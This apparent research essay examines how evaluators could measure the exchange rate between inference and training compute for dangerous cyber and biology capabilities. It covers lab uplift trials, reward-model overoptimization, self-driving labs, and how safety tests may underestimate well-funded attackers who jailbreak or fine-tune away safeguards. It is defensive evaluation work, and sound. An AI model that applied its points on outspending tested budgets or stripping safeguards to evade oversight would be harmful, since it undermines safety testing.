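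No published laboratory trial appears to have varied inference compute. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared one reasoning model with the internet alone. To measure r, a trial would need at least four groups, with a weaker and a stronger model each at a small and a large budget. By the standard formula, detecting a difference like the one on the cell task 80% of the time would take about 200 people per group, and detecting a rise from 5% to 10% on the core tasks would take about 430 per group. One of the people who ran the trial, writing for METR (2026), says it cost $1.9 million and that most costs are fixed, so offering participants another model is easy. Comparing separate groups would still take more participants.

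### What limits a person with a model

Reading time limits how much model output a person can use. The heaviest user in the trial used 1.4 million tokens, or about 36,000 per session. If all of that was text on a screen, reading it at 250 words a minute would take nearly two hours of a four-hour session, and reading 100 times as much would take 180 hours. The extra compute would therefore have to go into reasoning that the person never sees, or into generating many answers and selecting the best. Selecting the best requires checking the answers, which novices do poorly.

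For example, participants in the trial had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Those with models submitted their first requests for the DNA assembly task sooner, but they asked for the correct materials at about the same rate as those without, because the models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. An expert might have caught these errors.

Text is also a poor way to teach manual skill. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, likewise describes unwritten knowledge and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts. More tokens might produce a better description of how to handle cells, but the person would still have to practise.

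The number of attempts is small too. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, but those who succeeded on the three later tasks typically did so on their second attempt. In the formula for repeated attempts, n here is the number of experiments rather than answers. If each experiment has a 10% chance of success, two give a 19% chance of at least one success and three give 27%. Adding a third experiment to two therefore helps about as much as advice that raises the chance per experiment from 10% to nearly 15%.

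Some of these limits come from how the participants used the models and could ease over time. According to METR's account of the trial, many people may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and outside developers can take months to build useful tools around one. In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Practised users might gain more from a larger budget, so the trial is weak evidence about what a skilled person could do with the same models.

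### When one more experiment is worth more than 100 times the tokens

A baker's bread won't rise. There are eight possible causes, all equally likely, such as old yeast, too much salt or water that is too hot, and exactly one is responsible. Each test means baking a loaf, which takes a day. If the baker corrects one thing per loaf, finding the cause takes 4.4 loaves on average. The baker could instead correct four things in the first loaf. If it rises, the cause is among those four, and if not, it is among the other four. Halving the remaining possibilities with each loaf finds the cause in three loaves.

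A model that uses more tokens and finds the better plan saves the baker 1.4 loaves on average. More thinking can't reduce the number further, because each loaf gives only one of two results, and it takes three such results to separate eight equally likely causes. If the flour runs out after two loaves, two causes remain and a guess is right half the time. Using 100 times the tokens wouldn't improve those odds, but baking one more loaf would identify the cause.

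Training can still help at that point. A model that has learned that old yeast causes half of all such failures would test the yeast first and need 2.4 loaves on average instead of 3. So r could be high for a baker still correcting one thing at a time, but it is zero for a baker who already has the best plan, because more inference saves no loaves while more knowledge saves 0.6 of a loaf.

Real experiments are noisier, and their results can point to causes that nobody had listed. But in laboratory work the score always depends on the number of experiments, e, as well as on training and inference, so the exchange rate r has to be measured with e held fixed. A rate measured with three experiments may not hold with 300. Games and mathematics have no such term because checking a result there uses only compute.

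### Searching against a software score

Designing a binder, a protein that attaches to a chosen target, is a common first step towards a medicine. Programs that predict protein structures can also estimate how likely a candidate is to fit its target, which designers use as a score. *Scaling Atomistic Protein Binder Design with Generative Pretraining and Test-Time Compute* (2026), from Nvidia and several universities, divides earlier methods into two groups. Some train a generator on known pairs of proteins and then draw candidates from it. Others train no generator and repeatedly adjust each candidate to raise its score. The first group relies on training compute and the second on inference compute.

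The paper's own system, Proteína-Complexa, trains a generator and then searches among its outputs, guided by the score. It had more successes than the search-only methods at equal compute, so a trained generator makes search more efficient. Estimating an exchange rate would require several generators trained with different amounts of compute.

Software also judges success here, and the researchers derived the scores that guide the search from the criteria they use to judge the results. A curve of successes against compute therefore shows how well the search meets the software's criteria, not how many of the proteins would bind in a laboratory.

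*ProteoCraft* (2026) includes a partial safeguard. Its search uses a faster version of a structure predictor, and the researchers then rescore the candidates with the original. Average quality was comparable, although the paper cautions that the search needs repeating from several starting points. Rescoring catches errors that the speed-up introduced, but not errors that both versions share, which a long search is likely to find.

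Experiments on language models show how a search exploits shared errors. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a scorer called the gold model stood in for the truth, and smaller proxy models learned to imitate it. The researchers then picked the answers that a proxy rated highest and checked them against the gold model. When they picked the best of n answers, the true gain followed

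gain = d(α − βd), where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far the selection moves the answers away from what the model would normally write. The constants α and β depend on the proxy: α sets how fast the gain rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. The table uses made-up values, with α equal to 1 for both scorers.

| Candidates searched | True gain, β = 0.25 | True gain, β = 0.20 |
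|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 1.14 |

With the first scorer, the best result comes at about 150 candidates, and searching 100,000 loses nearly 40% of the gain. Accuracy also fell when Snell and colleagues searched longer on easy questions. Past the peak, the inference slope and r are both negative.

The second scorer, whose β is a fifth smaller, reaches its peak at about 1,400 candidates. Its peak is 25% higher, and the useful range of search is about 1 OOM longer. Using compute to train a better scorer can therefore extend the span of inference for an unchanged generator. In the 2022 experiments, α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy, which made the peak predictable for proxies of different sizes.

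Returns to better scorers diminish, however. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of answers and found that the peak gain rose with the square root of the logarithm of that number. By this formula, going from 6,000 to 60,000 comparisons adds about 13% less to the peak gain than going from 600 to 6,000.

The proxy's score keeps rising after the true gain has peaked, so someone who watches only that score misses the peak. An evaluator who judges computational designs with the program that guided the search would therefore report too long a span. The size of this error is unknown for biology, because the constants come from language-model answers and no comparable curve for protein design, measured against laboratory results, appears to be public.

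### Laboratories that run themselves

A robotic laboratory can return experimental results to a model without waiting for a person to do the lab work. The idea is older than language models. According to *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories*, a robot called Adam was the first machine to form hypotheses about yeast genes and test them itself, and its makers reported its discoveries in 2009.

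The largest such study with a language model is on a harmless problem. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' automated laboratory. GPT-5 designed recipes for making a fluorescent protein in a cell extract, robots mixed them, and GPT-5 received the measured yields for the next round.

| Round | Recipes tested | What was new | Result |
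|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,502 | No earlier data | Starting point |
| 1 | 1,656 | Results of round 0 | Lower cost, similar yield |
| 2 | 3,586 | More ingredients to choose from | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 3 | 3,211 | Internet, analysis tools, a rival group's recipe, better extract and DNA | Large improvement in both |
| 4 | 4,244 | Little besides new results | Lower cost, higher yield |
| 5 | 7,809 | A rubric for choosing designs | Similar cost, much higher yield |

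The costs in the table are per litre of reaction. Over six rounds and six months, the best cost per gram of protein fell to $422, 40% below the $698 another group had published, and the yield was 27% higher. Smith and colleagues took the $698 from that group's paper and used a different extract and different DNA, so GPT-5's designs may not account for the whole difference.

Feedback mattered. Round 1 had less than a quarter as many recipes as round 0 and still produced cheaper ones. Round 4 is the clearest evidence, because it did better than round 3 with a similar approach. Round 3 improved the most, but too many things changed at once to credit any one of them.

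The study also tested a substitute for experiments by having another language model, told to act as a senior scientist, grade the designs in the first three rounds before the robots ran them. The best recipes came from designs with both high and low grades, and costs kept falling in two later rounds without grading. Smith and colleagues couldn't establish that the grades picked out better designs. If the grades carry no information, generating 100 times as many designs and running those with the highest grades would be no better than choosing at random.

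Faster or longer reasoning would have saved little time. Each batch incubated for about 20 hours, so six rounds needed at least five days. Most of the six months must have gone on running 480 plates of reactions, buying ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and fixing problems such as uneven dispensing. OpenAI says reagent cost becomes the limiting factor at this scale. The study used one model and did not compare token budgets, so it does not measure how performance changes with training or inference compute.

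A closed loop can also work with much less prior training than GPT-5 had. *Self-driving laboratories to autonomously navigate the protein fitness landscape* (Rapp, Bremner and Romero, 2024) describes four software agents that learned from robotic experiments how an enzyme's sequence affects its heat tolerance. The agents searched differently, but all four quickly found heat-tolerant enzymes. On a narrow problem with a reliable measurement, experimental data may replace some of both training and inference compute.

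Even the fastest laboratories check far fewer candidates than a computer can. *Protein engineering*, a review of the field, reports that some robotic platforms analyse tens of thousands of samples a day. AlphaCode generated a million candidates for one programming problem, and testing that many at 10,000 a day would take 100 days. Many design projects are much slower. *AI-Driven De Novo Binder Design*, another review, describes a shift from monthly to weekly or daily cycles of design and testing, which requires automation.

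Both closed loops also had a property that an instrument could measure directly, either a protein's glow or its heat tolerance. A project would get much less feedback from the same robots if its success took weeks to appear or could be recognized only by an expert.

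## Borrowing a rate or measuring one in the hazardous domain

Only the first six cases in the table have a measured exchange rate, and they come from a board game, programming, mathematics, a science exam and medical advice. For network attacks, virology and laboratory work, researchers have published at most part of an inference-scaling curve.

| Case | Checker | Cost of a failed attempt | Reliance on stored knowledge | What researchers measured |
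|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | Rules of the game | Compute only | Low | Rate (0.6 to 1.45) and span |
| Contest programming, unlimited submissions | Full tests | Compute only | Low | Rate (0.5 to 0.67); span up to 6 OOMs, partly extrapolated |
| Contest programming, ten submissions | Example tests | One of ten submissions | Low | Rate (0.69) and span (1.45 OOMs) |
| School mathematics | Learned verifier | Compute only | Low | Rate, from about 1 on easy questions to 0 on hard ones |
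| GPQA science exam | Answer key that users lack | Compute only, in the test | Medium | Rough rate (0.7 to 0.9) |
| HealthBench advice | Rubric that users lack | Compute only, in the test | Disputed | Rate near 0 for one pair of models; flat curve |
| Attack exercises | Captured flag | Compute only | Medium | Curve, still rising at 50 million tokens |
| Defended networks | Access gained | Possible detection | Medium | Nothing public |
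| Incident investigation | Hint after a wrong answer | Lost points | Medium | Two budgets with nearly equal scores |
| Questions about a given molecule | Software, for some answers | Compute only | Low | Curve, about 28 points per OOM |
| Reaction outcomes | Experiment | Materials and time | High | No significant gain from more reasoning |
| Virology troubleshooting | Experiment | Materials and time | High | Scores with and without reasoning |
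| Laboratory work by novices | Experiment | Materials and time | High, plus manual skill | Neither slope |
| Protein binder design | Software score | Compute, then a laboratory test | Medium | Successes by the software's own criteria |

An evaluator who borrows a rate for one of the lower rows has to choose an upper row to take it from.

### Subject or structure

Choosing a rate by subject works badly because rows on the same subject often disagree. In chemistry, longer reasoning helped a lot on questions about a given molecule but not on reaction outcomes that can't be deduced. In cyber, extra spending helped in attack exercises but hardly at all in incident investigations. In mathematics, extra attempts helped far more with a perfect checker than with a practical one. Rows from different subjects can also nearly agree, as o3-mini's chemistry curve and o1's AIME curve do.

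The structure of a task is a better guide than its domain to whether a borrowed rate will hold. McFadyen and colleagues suggest in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the key distinction is whether a benchmark lets a model use extra compute productively, by searching for longer, revising, using tools or checking its own work, and "not domain alone". *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* offers a reason why language models began to benefit from extra inference compute later than game-playing systems did. In many early uses, producing a correct answer was not much harder than checking one, so there was little point in producing many and picking the best. The gap is wider for longer tasks such as coding and planning.

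Among the features in the table, a chance of detection or a checker that accepts wrong answers shortens the span, while dependence on missing facts lowers the inference slope and therefore r. None of the features predicts the training slope, so they are a better guide to the shape of a curve than to the rate.

A checker doesn't guarantee a long span. Code has tests, but when *BeyondSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on work that goes beyond fixing a bug in one repository, the score rose with tokens at first, then flattened or fell. Many of the longest runs repeated their exploration or looped through repairs that didn't work, and a checker helps only if the model can act on its feedback. The plot of score against tokens probably makes extra tokens look worse than they are, because it pools runs by different models on different tasks, and hard tasks produce long failures. But *AI evals are becoming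 the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar result from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs agents on coding, web, science and customer-service tasks. Higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of its runs.

Researchers also chose these features after seeing the results, and with fourteen cases and three features, some pattern was likely to appear by chance. A fairer test would start with a written prediction, such as that performance will plateau early on the defended ranges that AISI is building.

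### Which error is dangerous

As before, the attacker has 100 times the tested budget, and the evaluator borrows r = 0.7 and assumes that returns continue over both orders of magnitude. The last column converts the result into years of growth in pre-training compute at 5x a year.

| Case | Training replaced | As a factor | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed: r = 0.7 over 2 OOMs | 1.4 OOMs | 25x | 2 |
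| True span only 0.5 OOM | 0.35 OOM | 2.2x | 0.5 |
| True r = 1 over 2 OOMs | 2 OOMs | 100x | 2.9 |

The borrowed figure is 11 times too high if the span is short and 4 times too low if r is 1. The underestimate is smaller but more dangerous, because the evaluator may clear a model that an attacker can make far more capable than it appeared in the test. An overestimate might lead a developer to delay a release or pay for safeguards that it doesn't need. The developer can discover that mistake later by running a longer test, but nobody has the same incentive to check a reassuring result.

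Ruiloba Portilla discusses an international agreement proposed by the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for runs above 10^22. A model trained just below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. Given 100 times the usual inference, it would perform like a model trained on about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP if r = 0.7, a quarter of the prohibited level, and like one trained at about the prohibited level if r = 1. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that training thresholds remain workable, partly because of the rate measured on GPQA. The margin under the proposal depends on whether that rate also holds for the tasks the agreement is meant to prevent.

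For defence, the dangerous error is the opposite one, overestimating r. A government might allow a capable model to circulate on the assumption that defenders can keep up by using more inference. If incident investigation gains only 3 points per OOM, relying on that assumption would leave the defenders exposed.

A cautious evaluator could borrow r = 1 with the full span and stop there if the model still seems safe. This is a sensible screen but not a guarantee, because r has taken higher values, about 1.45 for strong Hex agents and about 2 when Ord counted only reinforcement learning.

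Borrowing a rate also replaces one unknown slope, the gain from inference, with another, the gain from training. The rule gives a training equivalent, such as 25x, but the evaluator still has to work out what a model trained on 25x the compute could do in the hazardous domain. If each OOM of training adds 10 points to a cyber score, the borrowed rate predicts a gain of 14 points, because 25x is about 1.4 OOMs. But that rate comes from a different domain. If the model's real inference slope is 18 points per OOM, as in AISI's illustration, the gain over two OOMs of inference is 36 points.

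When the attacker uses the same model as the evaluator, the evaluator can read the answer directly from the inference-scaling curve, without r. An exchange rate is needed to set a training threshold, or to judge whether a smaller model that anyone can download could match a restricted one if its user used more inference. Ord's revised range, in which 10x the inference is worth 3x to 10x the pre-training, suits these uses better than a single number. Over 2 OOMs of inference, the range becomes 9x to 100x, which includes the case where r is 1 but not the case where the span is short.

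### Projecting from cheaper runs

Measuring at small budgets within the hazardous domain and projecting upwards avoids much of the problem with borrowing a rate, because the tasks, the checker and the knowledge required stay the same. In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* (May 2026), Tommaso Cerruti argues that adversaries may spend heavily when the payoff justifies it, including on other models that improve their attacks, so evaluators should assess risk at several levels of adversary effort and state the conditions under which each safety claim holds. For example, a developer might claim that a model is safe against someone who uses up to 10 million tokens per attempt, rather than simply safe.

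In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Noam Brown makes a related proposal that evaluators plot performance against compute. He also proposes that developers update their preparedness frameworks, the documents that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards, to account for realistic high-compute use. Where realistic use exceeds what an evaluator can afford to test, someone has to extrapolate the curve. AISI is developing methods for such forecasts and lists their reliability as an open question.

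Extrapolating from small token budgets can overestimate performance at large ones, even though the cyber curves are nearly straight. If a model solves 10% of tasks at 100,000 tokens and 28% at 1 million, a straight line on the logarithmic axis predicts 64% at 100 million. But if the curve levels off at 10 million, the true figure is 46%, and the two measurements at smaller budgets can't show this.

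Individual tasks are harder to project than a whole suite. If a model fails a task in all five low-budget runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from zero to 45%, and there is no trend to extrapolate when every result is zero. AISI's simulated corporate network is an extreme case, since no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Counting completed steps helps, because models make partial progress at budgets too small for a complete attack.

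Evaluators could test how good such forecasts are by adapting the protocol in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026). It cuts a run after 5, 10, 15 or 20% of its budget and has a forecaster, either a language model or a curve-fitting program, predict the best score the run will have reached at later points. The forecaster gives three quantiles, and the protocol compares its error with that of a naive forecast in which the score never improves again.

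For a cyber suite with a 50-million-token cap, a 5% cut would fall at 2.5 million tokens, the cap AISI used in its earlier time-horizon estimates. AISI could therefore hide everything after that point in its existing runs and ask for a forecast. The test would need to cover a longer projection, because a 5% cut covers only 1.3 OOMs and the attacker example covers 2. It would also need to give more weight to runs that stop improving after the cut. The protocol reports these separately from its main measure of skill, because the naive forecast is perfect on them and the error ratio is undefined. For an evaluator, these plateaus matter as much as continued improvement, and a forecaster that misses them will keep overestimating attackers.

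Forecasts calibrated on old models may also fail on new ones. AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons over the past year is about 60% steeper when models get 50 million tokens per task than when they get 2.5 million. A method fitted to last year's curves would therefore underestimate how much this year's models gain from extra tokens.

Irregular suggests choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. AISI and Irregular both found that this cost falls as the budget grows, then rises when extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The lowest point shows what an economical attacker would spend, but only if the evaluator finds it separately for tasks of different difficulty. Take the model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. If every run used its full budget, a success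 would take 40 million tokens at the small budget and 167 million at the large one. The small budget looks four times as efficient because its successes come only from tasks easy enough to solve quickly. If an attacker's target resembles one of the harder tasks, short attempts might never succeed, however many times the attacker repeats them.

### Measuring the whole curve

McFadyen and colleagues recommend running each benchmark over a wide range of budgets and publishing the curve along with the rules on submissions, feedback and parallel attempts. They want the range to include high budgets, which show what a well-funded group could do, and low budgets, which show what almost anyone could do. Comparisons between generations of models should use the same rules and range.

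Evaluators do not always know how far the range should extend. On Epoch AI's MirrorCode, where models rebuild existing programs from scratch, AISI notes that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. That is 20 times AISI's cap for attack exercises. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget", which an evaluator would find by checking whether a model has stopped solving new tasks as its budget rises.

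In *The Inference Gap* (2026), Luiz Felipe Caparelli Piochi proposes tying the range to deployment. Developers would declare the largest reasoning budget that users can set for each call to the model, and evaluators would test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. This would remove some guesswork, but Piochi notes that an agent can make hundreds of calls on one task, so the total budget would remain open. For open-weight models, whose users control their own computers, the proposal relies on disclosure in the documents published with the model.

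The proposal argues for testing at several budgets, citing the finding that small models can outperform models 14 times larger if they reason for longer. That matches the result of Snell and colleagues, which did not hold on the hardest questions. The argument doesn't depend on this finding, because the cyber curves directly support testing at several budgets.

Cost is the main objection to full curves. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs, or under $2 each, and repeating every run eight times for reliability would cost about $320,000. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier estimated in 2025 that thorough and timely evaluation might cost on the order of millions of dollars a year. Time is also a constraint. Some testers told Axios for *The people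 testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that they now get far less time to study models.

Cottier also explains why testing at the expensive end of the curve is worth the money. Running a model with a new capability soon gets much cheaper, so an expensive test today previews what many people will later be able to afford. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one general index falls about 73x a year. At that rate, a task that costs 100 times what an attacker can afford would become affordable in about 13 months. This rate is also borrowed, because nobody has shown that costs fall as fast on hazardous tasks.

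Evaluators save little compute by running fewer tasks when they test agents. For benchmarks of short questions, researchers have cut the compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best method reported in the same article cuts it by a factor of 2 to 3.5, by keeping only tasks that past systems solved 30% to 70% of the time. Extra inference may stop working on the hard tasks this method discards, so an exchange-rate curve drawn from the remaining tasks could make the span look too long.

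### Harmless tasks with the same structure

An evaluator could also measure the rate on harmless tasks built like the hazardous ones. Questions about failed yeast experiments, like those about failed pathogen experiments, mix recall with deduction, and checking an answer by experiment takes days. Models would not refuse the harmless tasks, and other researchers could repeat the work and read every transcript. The novice trial and the automated laboratory described above used harmless materials for similar reasons.

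A rate borrowed from yeast tasks may be wrong for pathogen tasks because the model may know less about pathogens. Published text probably covers yeast far better than rare pathogens, and a developer may also have removed hazardous material from the training data. Longer reasoning could then help the model recall facts about yeast, but not facts about the pathogen that it never learned. More training on the same filtered data would also help less with the pathogen, so the borrowed r could be too high or too low.

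The harmless task must also match the hazardous one in length. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short attack exercises but not on a long attack, so even one hazardous task can be a poor substitute for another. An evaluator could check the substitute by running one model on the harmless set and a small hazardous set with the same budgets. If the two curves bend at different points, the evaluator should not use the span measured on the harmless set.

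### A minimal measurement

Measuring r directly requires two models, one set of tasks and one set of rules. In a domain with automatic scoring, such as attack exercises, this would cost thousands of dollars.

The gpt-oss pair is a good candidate because the ratio of the two models' training compute is known, at about 9x. Anyone can run them, so the evaluator can set the inference budget and count the FLOP. The Pythia family would allow a cleaner comparison across training compute, because its developers published 154 checkpoints (saved copies made during training) for each of 16 models. But the eight Pythia models that Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tried on contest programming solved nothing in 10,000 attempts, so the family would probably score zero on a hazardous task too.

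Both models should get the same tools, scaffold, method of summarising long runs and number of submissions. The feedback should match what an attacker would have. In a cyber exercise, that is a captured flag. In written troubleshooting, the model should get no feedback, and the evaluator should score its first or last answer. If the models don't know their budget and the evaluator records when each success occurred, one set of runs at the largest budget also gives the scores at every smaller budget.

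The next step is to convert tokens into FLOP. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* gives the compute for one token as approximately

FLOP per token ≈ 2N + 2Ldn

where N is the number of parameters in use, L the number of layers, d the width of the attention output and n the length of the text the model is working on. The first term is about 10.2 billion FLOP for the larger gpt-oss model (5.1 billion active parameters) and 7.2 billion for the smaller (3.6 billion). The second term grows with the length of the text, so leaving it out understates the compute in long agent runs. Token totals can err in the other direction. AISI's budgets count input, and an agent may resend the same text at every turn although the system has stored most of the work of reading it. The evaluator should count each token once, when the model first processes it.

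Now suppose the smaller model needs 20 times the tokens to match the larger one's score. Using only the first term,

r = log₁₀(9) / log₁₀(20 × 3.6/5.1) = 0.95 / 1.15 ≈ 0.83

Without the adjustment for active parameters, r would be 0.73. The evaluator should repeat the comparison at several scores, as in this made-up example.

| Score to match | Tokens, larger model | Tokens, smaller model | Ratio in FLOP | r |
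|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 million | 2 million | 7.1 | 1.12 |
| 30% | 1 million | 20 million | 14.1 | 0.83 |
| 35% | 2 million | Not reached at 50 million | Over 17.6 | Under 0.77 |

The last row puts an upper limit on r and suggests that the span may be ending. Reporting only the average of the first two rows would hide this.

AISI reports that an attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average, running 71 tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 per model, or $7,100 for the gpt-oss pair. At the maximum, the pair would cost about $42,600. These prices were for frontier models, and the smaller gpt-oss models should cost less per token. The four-group laboratory trial described earlier would cost far more.

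### What could spoil the measurement

Sampling error is the most immediate problem. When a model succeeds about half the time, 355 independent runs give a standard error of 2.7 points, and the difference between two models has a standard error of 3.8 points. If the score rises by 18 points per OOM of inference, a 3.8-point error becomes an error of 0.21 OOM in the token gap. The 95% interval for r in the example then runs from about 0.6 to 1.3, which is too wide to distinguish 0.7 from 1, the difference that made borrowing dangerous. Running each task 20 times instead of five narrows the interval to between 0.7 and 1.0 and costs about $14,200 per model.

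The same 3.8-point error matters much more in a domain with a flat curve. At 3 points per OOM, it corresponds to more than one OOM of inference, so the measured r would be almost meaningless. An evaluator there should instead report an upper limit on the gain, for example that 100 times the tokens adds less than 10 points.

More runs also don't correct for an unlucky choice of tasks. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. If better-trained models also do worse on some tasks, r has no sensible value for those tasks, and two suites with different shares of them would give different averages. Resampling whole tasks instead of single runs would show how much the average depends on the choice of tasks.

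Refusals distort the exchange rate when one model refuses more often than the other. Suppose that at a given inference budget the larger model would solve 60% of tasks and the smaller one 40%, and that the smaller model gains 18 points per OOM of inference. The smaller model then needs 1.11 OOMs more inference to catch up, so r is 0.86 before any adjustment for active parameters. If the larger model refuses a fifth of its runs at random, its score falls to 48%, the gap shrinks to 0.44 OOM, and r rises to 2.1. If both models refuse a fifth, the gap and the slope shrink in proportion and r stays at 0.86. Discarding the refused runs works only when refusals are random, because a model that refuses the most dangerous tasks would leave an easier set behind.

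As with the Cybench refusals, the remedy is to test versions of both models without safeguards. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should report test results from before and after they add safeguards, because attackers may get around them by jailbreaking or fine-tuning the model. The earlier results give the exchange rate for an attacker who does so, while the later ones show whether the safeguards hold. It is also worth measuring how the later results change with more inference, since extra attempts may wear down a safeguard.

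Measuring the rate for closed models is difficult because their training compute is undisclosed. The formula needs only the ratio of training compute between two models, so a developer could publish that ratio without revealing either total. It could also compare two checkpoints from a single training run, which would remove differences in data and methods. An outside evaluator would have to trust the figure or inspect the developer's records.

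Publishing the results is also risky, because a full curve on a hazardous task shows an attacker what budget is enough, and the cost per success shows roughly what they would have to pay. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* urges evaluators to share complete run logs so that others needn't pay for the same tests again, but the log of a successful hazardous run contains the solution. To recompute r and the span, others need only an anonymous task number, the model, the tokens used and whether the run succeeded, for each run. The evaluator could publish those records for the harmless tasks and share the ones for hazardous tasks only with government testers and the developer.
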